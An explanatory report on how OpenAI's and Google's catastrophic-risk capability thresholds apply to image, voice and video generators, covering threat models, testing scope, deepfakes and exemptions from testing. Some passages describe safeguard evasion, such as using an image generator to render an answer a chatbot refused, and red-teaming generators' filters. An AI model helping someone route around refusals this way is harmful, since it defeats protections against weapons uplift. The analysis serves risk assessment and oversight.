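# How catastrophic-risk capability thresholds are applied to image, audio and video models

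## What is a capability threshold, and which models is it meant for?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has committed to apply stronger safeguards. Developers set thresholds for dangers that could kill large numbers of people or do enormous economic damage, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research faster than people can oversee it. The thresholds most relevant to image, voice and video models are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Both companies wrote their thresholds with language models in mind, which answer questions in text, write code and operate software tools.

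In April 2026 OpenAI nevertheless applied the safeguards of its threshold for high biological risk to ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company acted on an expert's review of images the model had made. It set the safeguards "as if" the model had reached the threshold, without declaring that it had.

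Both frameworks define dangerous abilities and set rules on which models to test, but neither has a rule written for media generators, the models whose main output is images, sound or video. The definitions and testing rules fit some of these generators much better than others.

### From a threat model to a published card

Setting a capability threshold begins with a threat model, an account of how someone, or an AI system acting alone, could cause a particular harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale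 or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI currently has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The developer starts with the threat model and works out what ability a model would need before the harm became a real prospect. Google looks for the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths, and calls the result a Critical Capability Level (CCL). OpenAI sets two levels in each category. High covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical covers those that create a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

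OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI can follow these with slower tests, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to draw out harmful output. Testers are supposed to get the best performance from the model that an attacker could, which is known as elicitation. They use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google runs equivalent tests, called "early warning evaluations", and sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL in case a model reaches the CCL before the next full assessment.

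OpenAI submits the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not just the scores. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on release and may act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. That sounds looser than the 2025 text, under which the group assesses each deployment within the framework's scope, but the post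 is a general account for the public and may not reflect any change in the rule.

A developer can also apply a threshold's safeguards without finding that a model has reached it, which is best described as precautionary treatment. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry although the company lacked definitive evidence. It then did the same with gpt-5-thinking, a language model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, explains that the company has treated a model as having crossed a new threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so. OpenAI's handling of Images 2.0 therefore followed a practice it had already established with language models.

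OpenAI's requirements depend on the level and category of capability a model reaches. For a model at High in biology or cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls to protect the model during development. For a model at High in self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and its guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate controls. To show that its protection against misuse is sufficient, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the model to use its dangerous ability, that monitors will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google asks for a "safety case", a reviewable argument that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

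The last step is publication, and for major deployments OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Media generators get their own cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists one for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and one for the voice model GPT-Live-1.1, alongside those for the GPT-6 language models.

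### Three kinds of media generator

How far a threshold can apply to a generator depends a good deal on how the generator works. The simplest case is a stand-alone diffusion model, such as OpenAI's older DALL·E. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. It learns from pictures and their captions, so what it learns about a technical subject is largely what the subject looks like. It can draw a convincing laboratory without being able to correctly explain anything that happens in one.

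Other generators are built on a language model. In a March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described 4o image generation as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model builds its output in sequence, choosing each piece based on the pieces before it, as a language model does when it writes a sentence. OpenAI called the difference from DALL·E fundamental and tied it to new capabilities and new risks. This matters for the biological threshold because text and pictures can draw on the same learned knowledge, so information that a chatbot would put into a paragraph can in principle appear as the labels and arrows of a diagram.

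Some generators also reason and use tools. OpenAI says the "thinking mode" in Images 2.0 can search the web for live data, make several images from one prompt and turn a basic request into a researched final picture. The content of the image therefore no longer depends only on what the network learned in training. However, the tools are for making pictures. In the card, OpenAI describes web search and reasoning, but nothing that would let the system attack a computer or run laboratory equipment.

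It is hard to tell from outside whether an image generator is built on a language model. OpenAI does not give the architecture of Images 2.0's standard mode in the card, but it reports "significantly enhanced world knowledge" and better handling of dense text. Both would be expected of a generator built on a language model, and both matter more to a biological threshold than photographic realism does.

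### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

The definitions come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, which is still the latest published text of its thresholds. When OpenAI published its separate legal framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to join up safeguards across training and deployment. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. However, when it designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it linked the designation to the April 2025 framework page. A week later, in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI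 assessed its new image models under the same three categories. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, mentions a further framework in preparation, on safety cases for training runs.

The table keeps as close to OpenAI's wording as a short paraphrase allows.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with basic technical training in a relevant field, and so "enables them to create" biological or chemical threats that are already known. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable for example to a new agent in the gravest class used by the US Centers for Disease Control; or, connected to tools and equipment, it completes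 the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. |
| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. | With tools, the model finds and develops working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention; or it devises and executes novel attack strategies from end to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. |
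| AI self-improvement | The model's impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against the same researchers' 2024 baseline. | The model fully automates AI research and development. The sign is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. |

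The High level in biology is the least tied to any medium. It uses the words "assistance" and "enables", and a person can get assistance from a labelled drawing as well as from a paragraph. OpenAI's fuller description of the category mentions access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, also without specifying the form of the help. It is harder for a media generator to meet the requirement that the assistance be "meaningful" relative to a 2021 baseline. Its pictures have to be accurate and get a novice further than that year's search engines, textbooks and diagrams would have.

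A model can reach the Critical threshold in biology in two ways. The first is by helping an expert develop a new threat. An expert could conceivably gain something from a picture, but nothing an image generator ordinarily does resembles inventing a new threat. The second is by completing the cycle itself, with equipment and no human help. A model that only returns images to users cannot do this, because it requires the model to take actions.

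Almost all of the cybersecurity wording concerns code and action. "Automating", "exploitation", "execute" and "tool-augmented" all describe a system that runs programs against other computers. The High level is slightly broader than it looks, because the word "including" makes automation only one example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. In principle, a generator that rendered correct technical answers as text in an image could also remove a bottleneck if people typed the answers out and used them, though this would be a slow way to scale an attack. The self-improvement levels are the furthest from media generation, since both compare the model to a research worker, who reads, codes and runs experiments.

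### Google's Critical Capability Levels

The current version of Google's framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. When it released the previous version in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Google's definitions are shorter than OpenAI's and depend more on the size of the harm.

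| Domain | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Uplift level 1: the model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale as the result. |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1: the model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. |
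| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Level 1: the model is manipulative enough to shift what people believe and do, systematically and to a substantial degree, in high-stakes settings that Google has identified. The shift has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and extra harm on a severe scale must be a reasonable expectation. |
| Machine-learning research: acceleration | Level 1: people have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. |
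| Machine-learning research: automation | Level 1: the model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. |

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Google measures it against a world without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Version 3.1 of Google's framework also adds a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. In the chemical and biological domain, this tier uses the same actors and the same kind of scenario, so a model could reach it with less uplift. A media generator is more likely to reach this tier than the higher one.

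The word "uplift" doesn't imply any particular medium, and Google's cyber level is worded more broadly than OpenAI's. It is based on how much a model helps with attacks and doesn't mention automation, so a model could meet it by helping a person who carries out the attack. The machine-learning levels involve research work and, in practice, code. Harmful manipulation requires a conversation, because the change in belief has to come about in the course of interactions with the model. A voice model that talks with people fits this wording, but an image generator fits only if its exchanges with the person prompting it are what changes that person's mind.

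### Which models a developer must test

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3
- any agentic system, including important ones used only inside the company, that substantially advances the frontier
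- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning, released weights or major new features, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger) whose capability has risen unexpectedly far

Where coverage is ambiguous, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

None of this excludes an image or voice model or clearly includes one. A media generator is covered if it meets the general test of a "plausible chance", but that test is circular because OpenAI must judge what the model could do before deciding whether to measure it. The example about major new features is more concrete. Giving an image generator web search and a reasoning stage, as OpenAI did with thinking mode, looks like such a feature, though it triggers a new assessment only if the old one no longer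 fits.

OpenAI also states in a footnote that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This sensibly saves work on text models, but it helps less with a generator whose base model (the language or multimodal model from which the developer builds it) is itself treated as High, as gpt-5-thinking was. The framework has no presumption either way about such a generator, so the answer depends on what knowledge from the base model it can still convey in pictures or sound.

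Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It defines a frontier model as one that has significant generality, performs a wide range of distinctive tasks, and has agentic and reasoning abilities near or above those of Google's other models. A stand-alone video generator, however good, is unlikely to meet this definition. Google "may" run a preliminary check on other models to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not commit to doing so.

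An image generator derived from a Gemini model could count as a new version of a model Google has already assessed, because Google treats checkpoints and versions as one model if their base abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new version needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check this, Google compares the provenance, size, modality and general benchmark scores of versions after each post-training run (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour). A move from text to images is a change in modality and therefore a listed reason to look again, but Google decides whether the change is material.

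Other developers' policies can be compared only roughly on this point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records which elements appear in twelve companies' policies. It lists Meta's and Microsoft's policies under the headings for evaluation frequency, elicitation and conditions for halting development plans. Amazon's is listed under only the first two. xAI's is listed under none of the three, although METR credits it with provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. These headings do not show whether a policy covers image or voice generators. A rule on evaluation frequency, for example, only sets when covered models are due for testing.

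### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI also set thresholds for persuasion until April 2025, when it removed them in version 2 of its framework. It said the framework addresses a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for laws on the provenance of AI-made content. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

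In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this "entirely unpersuasive". He quoted the old Critical level, which described a model able to create "(potentially interactive) content" strong enough "to convince almost anyone to take action". He argued that society could not cope with that, even with advance warning. He thought OpenAI should not pass on responsibility for the old High level either, which he described as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". In his view, such a framework is meant to track a danger well before it becomes a problem.

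Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on at least one point. Version 2 created "research categories" for dangers that do not yet meet the tracking criteria but deserve study, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk there. It could have done the same with persuasion but instead removed it from the framework. OpenAI would presumably reply that influence operations cause diffuse, gradual harm, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy. That description fits present-day propaganda fairly well, but not the system in the old Critical definition.

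Removing persuasion matters more for media generators than for language models because it was the category that suited them best. The remaining categories concern technical help and autonomous work, for which pictures and videos are usually of little use. Realism matters mainly for deception. The first new risk OpenAI lists in the Images 2.0 card is "more convincing deepfakes", including political ones, which it handles under its ordinary usage policies. The Preparedness Framework no longer states a level of persuasive power at which an image model would trigger its safeguards.

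OpenAI's legal framework only partly restores manipulation as a subject. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the systemic risks OpenAI must address. But it sets capability tiers for cyber, chemical and biological, and loss-of-control risks, and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. A practical argument for this preference is that the effect of a forged image depends on who spreads it and when, which a test before release cannot measure. However, this approach means that no result obtained before release can count as crossing a threshold for manipulation.

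Google kept a threshold for manipulation, but it requires interactions with the model, which leaves out much of what media generators can do. If one person makes a forged video and a million people watch it, only the maker has interacted with the model, and the maker already knows the video is false. OpenAI's old Critical level instead referred to content, and the words "potentially interactive" made conversation optional.

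## How could an image, a voice or a video contribute to catastrophic harm?

A media generator could contribute to a catastrophe in at least four ways. It could put written instructions into an image, or demonstrate a physical technique that is hard to explain in words. It could produce fakes realistic enough for fraud, break-ins or mass deception. It could also supply pictures and voices to a larger automated system. Most people who can use a generator can also use a language model chatbot, often in the same app, so in each case the generator adds to the danger only if it gives them something the chatbot can't or won't.

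### Instructions inside an image

Realism adds little to a set of instructions. Someone learning to bake bread can use a crude drawing with the right quantities, temperatures and order of steps, but not a photorealistic picture of a kitchen. To produce useful instructions, a generator must therefore be able to render dense text and attach a diagram's labels and arrows to the right parts. It also needs world knowledge, because otherwise it can only lay out facts the user has supplied, which may make them easier to follow but teaches the user nothing new.

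Recent generators have some of this knowledge. In one example from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), GPT-Image-2, the developer version of OpenAI's Images 2.0 model, turned an open-ended prompt into a polished, multi-panel infographic on drug design. But a polished infographic can still be wrong, so tests that check each part of the content are better evidence.

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 1,000 drawing problems across ten subjects, modelled on exams such as A-levels. Each problem has about seven scoring points, such as whether a molecule contains exactly eight carbon atoms, and GPT-5 marked the drawings against them. Under the strict score, an image counts as correct only if it meets every point and its spelling, readability and internal logic are almost perfect. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

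| Model | Biology, strict | Chemistry, strict | All subjects, strict | All subjects, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 75.6% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 56.4% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 22.8% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 62.2% |

GPT-Image-1.5 got more than three times as many problems fully right as its predecessor, so accuracy has improved quickly. The gap between the strict and relaxed scores suggests that the better models mostly make small errors. How much a small error matters depends on the reader. An expert might notice a misplaced arrow and ignore it, but OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who might not recognize the mistake.

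Image generators do worse on crowded figures. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities asked nine models to recreate 1,300 illustrations from natural-science papers, then checked every object, label and relation separately. GPT Image 2 scored 0.809 out of 1 on the objects the prompt asked for, 0.573 on the relations between them and 0.389 on the text. The biology figures required about 21 labels each, so at that rate about eight would count as correct. The scoring is harsh, since a label counts only if its wording matches exactly.

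The team also measured how much relevant content the models added unprompted, which is closer to what uplift requires. GPT Image 2 scored only 0.141 on labels that appeared in the published figure but not in the prompt. On average, over half of the text it produced matched neither the figure nor the prompt. Some of these additions may have been correct, but a novice couldn't easily tell which. The tests date from April 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI claims more accurate content in images that include real-world information, but does not quantify the improvement.

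Google publishes ratings for the factual accuracy of infographics. They use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings reflects how often one model beats the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) rates the new model at 1,074 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 881, so the new model should win about three in four comparisons. Letting the new model reason and search the web raises its rating to 1,114. These ratings indicate that infographics are getting more accurate and that search helps, but they don't measure what share of the facts is correct.

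Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes the model's text rendering as "poor in small text (often blurry in 1k model), long paragraphs, page length" and calls the model "still limited" in advanced uses of world knowledge and in factuality. Google repeated both descriptions for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image three months later.

### How many images would a ten-page protocol need?

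As a harmless example of these limits, suppose someone wants a ten-page guide to baking sourdough as a set of images. At 500 words a page, the guide has 5,000 words. A "1k" image is about 1,024 pixels on each side, and margins leave roughly 900 pixels for text. If letters average 20 pixels in width and lines are 45 pixels apart, each image holds 20 lines of about seven words, or 140 words. The guide would need 36 images.

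With smaller letters, 10 pixels wide on lines 25 pixels apart, an image would hold about 540 words, so only ten images would be needed. But this is probably the kind of small text that Google says often comes out blurry. At the larger letter size, an image four times as wide and four times as tall would hold over 2,000 words, so three would be enough if the generator could keep that much text accurate.

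Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than the number of images. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, Images 2.0 can make up to eight linked images in one pass, so 36 would take only five requests. But if each image had a 70% chance of being entirely correct, about Nano Banana Pro's strict score in GenExam, and the errors were independent, a set of ten would be free of errors only about 3% of the time. The user could replace the faulty images, but would first have to identify them.

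A chatbot can give 5,000 words of instructions as text, which the user can search, copy and ask questions about. Putting instructions that long into an image, audio or video adds almost nothing and may introduce errors. A generator could add more by producing a single page that shows how parts fit together. The expert who reviewed Images 2.0 for OpenAI found a few of its biological images accurate enough to potentially help a novice. In *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five raters compared 100 harmful images with text versions of the same material. On average, they found the images more useful for every purpose in the study, including helping someone carry out a harmful action. They judged only how useful the material appeared, and nobody tried to use it.

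The generator could matter much more to someone whose chatbot refuses to help. A generator with knowledge similar to that of OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking, but weaker biological safeguards, could put the refused answer into a picture. This would add no knowledge beyond the text model's, but it would bypass that model's safeguards. Zhu and colleagues found that 11 image generators refused, on average, only 2.45% of 669 requests for images with a harmful purpose. Chemical and biological risk was one of ten subject areas, which also included bad medical advice and financial fraud, so the average may not reflect how generators handle the most dangerous requests.

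### Demonstrating a physical technique

Some skills are hard to learn from text. A written description of a knot, for example, is much harder to follow than a demonstration. Know-how that people have trouble putting into words is called tacit knowledge. Laboratory work involves a good deal of it, so accurate written instructions may not be enough to make a novice competent. A video can show grip, angle, speed and how a material should look at each stage. A language model can only describe these things, so a video generator could add something new.

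The demonstration would have to be physically correct, not just look real. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) that Google's Veo 3 "generates video and audio with extreme faithfulness". That is a judgement about how lifelike the clips are, and a lifelike clip could still show someone tying a knot that would come undone. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its image models have weaknesses in 3D reasoning and occasionally confuse left and right. A video model with the same weaknesses would be a poor way to learn manual skills.

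GenExam, FVH-Bench and the Shanghai team's benchmark all score images, and none measures whether people perform a technique better after studying generated media. A suitable trial would give one group a chatbot and another the same chatbot plus generated videos, then have both attempt a harmless laboratory task. The danger is plausible, but it remains unmeasured without results from such a trial.

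The 2021 baseline is particularly hard for generated video to exceed, because plenty of real instructional footage of common laboratory techniques was already online by then. A generated video would add most for techniques with no public footage, but a generator also has the least footage of those to learn from. A model might overcome this shortage if it combined a language model's information about a procedure with accurate modelling of how hands and materials behave.

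Voice models can help more modestly, by talking someone through a task while their hands are busy. A text model could have written the same words, so most of the dangerous content would show up in a transcript.

### Faked evidence, faces and voices

Realism matters most for deception, which is probably where a media generator adds most to what a chatbot can do. A language model can write a message from an invented bank manager, and a media generator can add the bank statement, the photograph and, if it produces speech, the manager's voice. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, images had their largest advantage over text for fabricating evidence or simulating a digital interface, such as a screenshot of a conversation. But the fakes were far from perfect. Three AI models rated how usable the generators' images were, and fabricated evidence scored lowest of the five types, at 3.57 out of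 5.

Most fraud, however costly for its victims, falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Deception could reach that scale in a couple of ways. A forged voice or credential could start a cyberattack by getting the attacker past the staff who protect an important computer system. Forged evidence could also set off a panic or a military response if it reached crowds or leaders during a crisis, when they have no time to check it.

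### Should deepfakes have a capability threshold?

The argument for counting deception as a catastrophic risk rests mainly on how bad the worst case would be. If a forged report of an attack provoked a real one, the harm would be as severe and irreversible as anything in OpenAI's tracked categories. Generators also make fakes cheaper and more plentiful than they were in 2021, which is relevant to OpenAI's requirement that a harm be new. People already make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image products, although most are presumably harmless. Mowshowitz's case for tracking dangers early applies here too.

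The opposing view is that deepfakes are serious but a threshold is the wrong way to deal with them. A threshold works best when a new ability appears at an identifiable level and calls for new safeguards. Generators can already make convincing fakes, and each improvement makes the problem somewhat worse. Much of the harm falls on individuals, as with sexual images of real people, and preventing it requires deciding whether to allow each image, which is the purpose of a content policy. OpenAI follows this approach for Images 2.5, as it did for Images 2.0, and filters both prompts and images.

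OpenAI tests this protection by counting the harmful images that get through. In the political category, 0.35% and 0.71% of adversarial prompts to the two Images 2.5 models produced an unsafe image that reached the user, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and three images out of about 280, and the differences are not statistically significant. The test measures how well the filters work and can't show how persuasive the images that get past them would be.

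A content policy can also miss images that are harmful because of how someone will use them, such as a forged invoice, which may contain nothing that looks forbidden. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT Image 2 refused only about one in twenty requests, though this was more than any other generator refused. More than nine in ten of the images it made scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they realised the harmful purpose. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.0, unsafe images would have reached the user for only 1.64% of adversarial prompts. The prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each test counts as harmful.

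False information presents a related difficulty, because a generator or filter may have to detect that a claim is false. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) describes a test of this in which GPT-Image-2 and two other generators produce images that contain a verdict on a claim. GPT-5.4 then interprets the verdict.

Content policy seems better suited than capability thresholds to most deepfakes, since even a fairly weak generator can make harmful ones. It is less reassuring for a forgery in a military crisis, where a single image that gets through could be enough to cause catastrophic harm. But a threshold for that danger would require testing how people behave in a crisis, which would be very hard to do realistically before release.

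Impersonation used in a cyberattack is easier to fit into the existing framework, because deceiving staff can be one of the bottlenecks that OpenAI's High cybersecurity level refers to. OpenAI could therefore test how much a generator helps with impersonation without bringing back its persuasion category. When OpenAI assessed Images 2.0, it reasoned that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale cyberattacks, which doesn't address impersonation.

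### Generators inside automated systems

OpenAI has made Images 2.5 available in Codex, its coding product, and offers related models through an API, which lets other software request images automatically. An AI agent running a fraud could research a target, write the messages and request a matching photograph or document, then do the same for thousands of other people without needing a person to make each fake.

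Most of the danger in such a system would still come from the language model that plans and acts. That model can already draw charts with code and build a working copy of a web page, which for many purposes is more useful than a picture of one. The generator adds what is difficult to produce with code, mainly photographs, faces and voices. The generator would matter most when the system has to pass for a person or show evidence of an event, and much less when the system is designing something or attacking software directly.

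Tests of single images can't measure how much an image generator helps an agent complete a task. A better test would compare how often the same agent succeeds at the same task with and without the generator. OpenAI already has to assess its most advanced agents and could include such a test. This would be harder when an outside developer connects one company's generator to another company's agent, because the two companies may not have tested them together.

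## When do developers conclude that a generator needs no test of its own?

Testing a generator takes time and expert labour, and developers have often decided they could do without it. They have used two arguments. The scope argument is that a model cannot reach a threshold because of the kind of thing it does. In an inherited assessment, the developer draws a conclusion about one model from tests of a related model. The table gives OpenAI's and Google's grounds for their decisions about six generators, starting with OpenAI's video generator Sora.

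| Generator | Biology and similar weapons | Cybersecurity | Autonomy or AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Scope argument | Scope argument | Scope argument |
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Inherited from GPT-4o | Inherited from GPT-4o | Inherited from GPT-4o |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Inherited from Gemini 3 Pro | Inherited from Gemini 3 Pro | Inherited from Gemini 3 Pro |
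| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Own test | Scope argument | Scope argument |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Own test | Own test | Scope argument |

### The scope argument

Written out in full, the scope argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can reach the threshold only if it can do a certain thing, such as run code against other computers.
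2. Models of this kind cannot do that thing, however skilled the user.
3. Therefore this model cannot reach the threshold, and the developer has no need to test it.

OpenAI's framework covers only deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so OpenAI has no duty to test a generator that has no such chance. If it wrongly concludes that a generator falls outside the framework, it skips the test that would have exposed the mistake.

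The earliest example in the table comes from OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Sora was a diffusion model that made clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI's framework then tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and a joint category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI reported no evidence of significant risk in any category except persuasion. It reasoned that the other risks come from models that interact with computer systems, have scientific knowledge or make decisions autonomously, which were all "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool".

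This argument is convincing for computer systems and autonomy, because Sora took in text, images and video and returned video, so it had no means of operating a computer or pursuing a task independently. It is less convincing for scientific knowledge, which a network picks up gradually from training data. Nobody can tell how much a model has learned from the label "video generator", and OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". The company's internal evaluations covered nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence. Outside red-teamers tested more than 15,000 generations, mostly looking for prohibited content and ways around the filters. Neither exercise was designed to measure whether Sora could show a laboratory procedure correctly.

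OpenAI's conclusion was still very probably right, since a 20-second clip has little room for technical detail. But that limit applied to one product in 2024, and the word "currently" suggests that OpenAI expected it to change. Sixteen months later, its expert reviewer found that a few biological images from Images 2.0 might help a novice, so OpenAI could no longer treat biology as out of scope for its generators.

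On persuasion, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora might contribute to impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). It responded with safeguards, including measures against generating likenesses of well-known public figures, and metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting to help establish where a video came from. OpenAI did not give Sora a risk level for persuasion in its discussion of the framework, so readers can't tell how close it thought the model was to the old threshold.

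OpenAI treated cybersecurity as out of scope for Images 2.0, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale cyberattacks. It excluded AI self-improvement for the same reason.

However, a language model can't execute code by itself either; it produces text that other software runs. If that were enough for an exemption, a chatbot without tools would also be exempt, yet OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. So the argument must depend mainly on whether the generator can create useful code. A generator that renders dense text can put a program into a picture, and ordinary text-recognition software can turn it back into text. There is good reason to doubt that the program would work, because image generators still get many words wrong in crowded figures, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. But this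 is a reason to expect a low score on a test, and it becomes weaker as text rendering improves.

Thinking mode also complicates the premise, which is about image models. In this mode, the system reasons about the request and searches the web before it draws, using what OpenAI calls "our reasoning stack". The part that reasons may be able to write code even if the part that draws cannot. OpenAI could fairly reply that it assesses its reasoning models separately, but it would then be relying on those assessments instead of the scope argument, and would need different evidence.

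The argument is much stronger for self-improvement, where a model at the High threshold would have to be as useful as a research engineer. A model that returns pictures falls far short of this, even if it answers many machine-learning questions correctly. An OpenAI researcher would also get much better help from the company's language models.

In the Sora, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cards, OpenAI says only that it does "not have evidence" of the risks it excludes. That lack of evidence would be significant if OpenAI had searched seriously, but it means much less where the company has used the scope argument to avoid testing. In those cases, the conclusion rests entirely on the two premises.

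### Why did OpenAI start testing image models on cybersecurity?

In the Images 2.5 card from September 2026, OpenAI repeated its sentence about code but applied it only to self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it adapted tests written for language models and found both versions of Images 2.5 below the High threshold.

OpenAI gives no reason in the card for the change. It also doesn't describe any new ability to run programs, so the premise about code seems to have been as true in September as in April. OpenAI may have decided that the premise didn't rule out enough, since its definition of High isn't limited to automated attacks. Convenience may also have mattered, because OpenAI used the same method for biology and adding cybersecurity probably took little extra work.

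OpenAI's language models had also become a greater concern. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity. By the time OpenAI published the Images 2.5 card, it had also designated Astra as Critical. An image generator that shares knowledge with models like these could have more dangerous knowledge to put into a picture.

The test result makes OpenAI's April conclusion more credible, because if Images 2.5 is below High in cybersecurity, the older Images 2.0 probably was too. The result provides little support for the April reasoning, though, because a model can score below High for many reasons other than being an image model.

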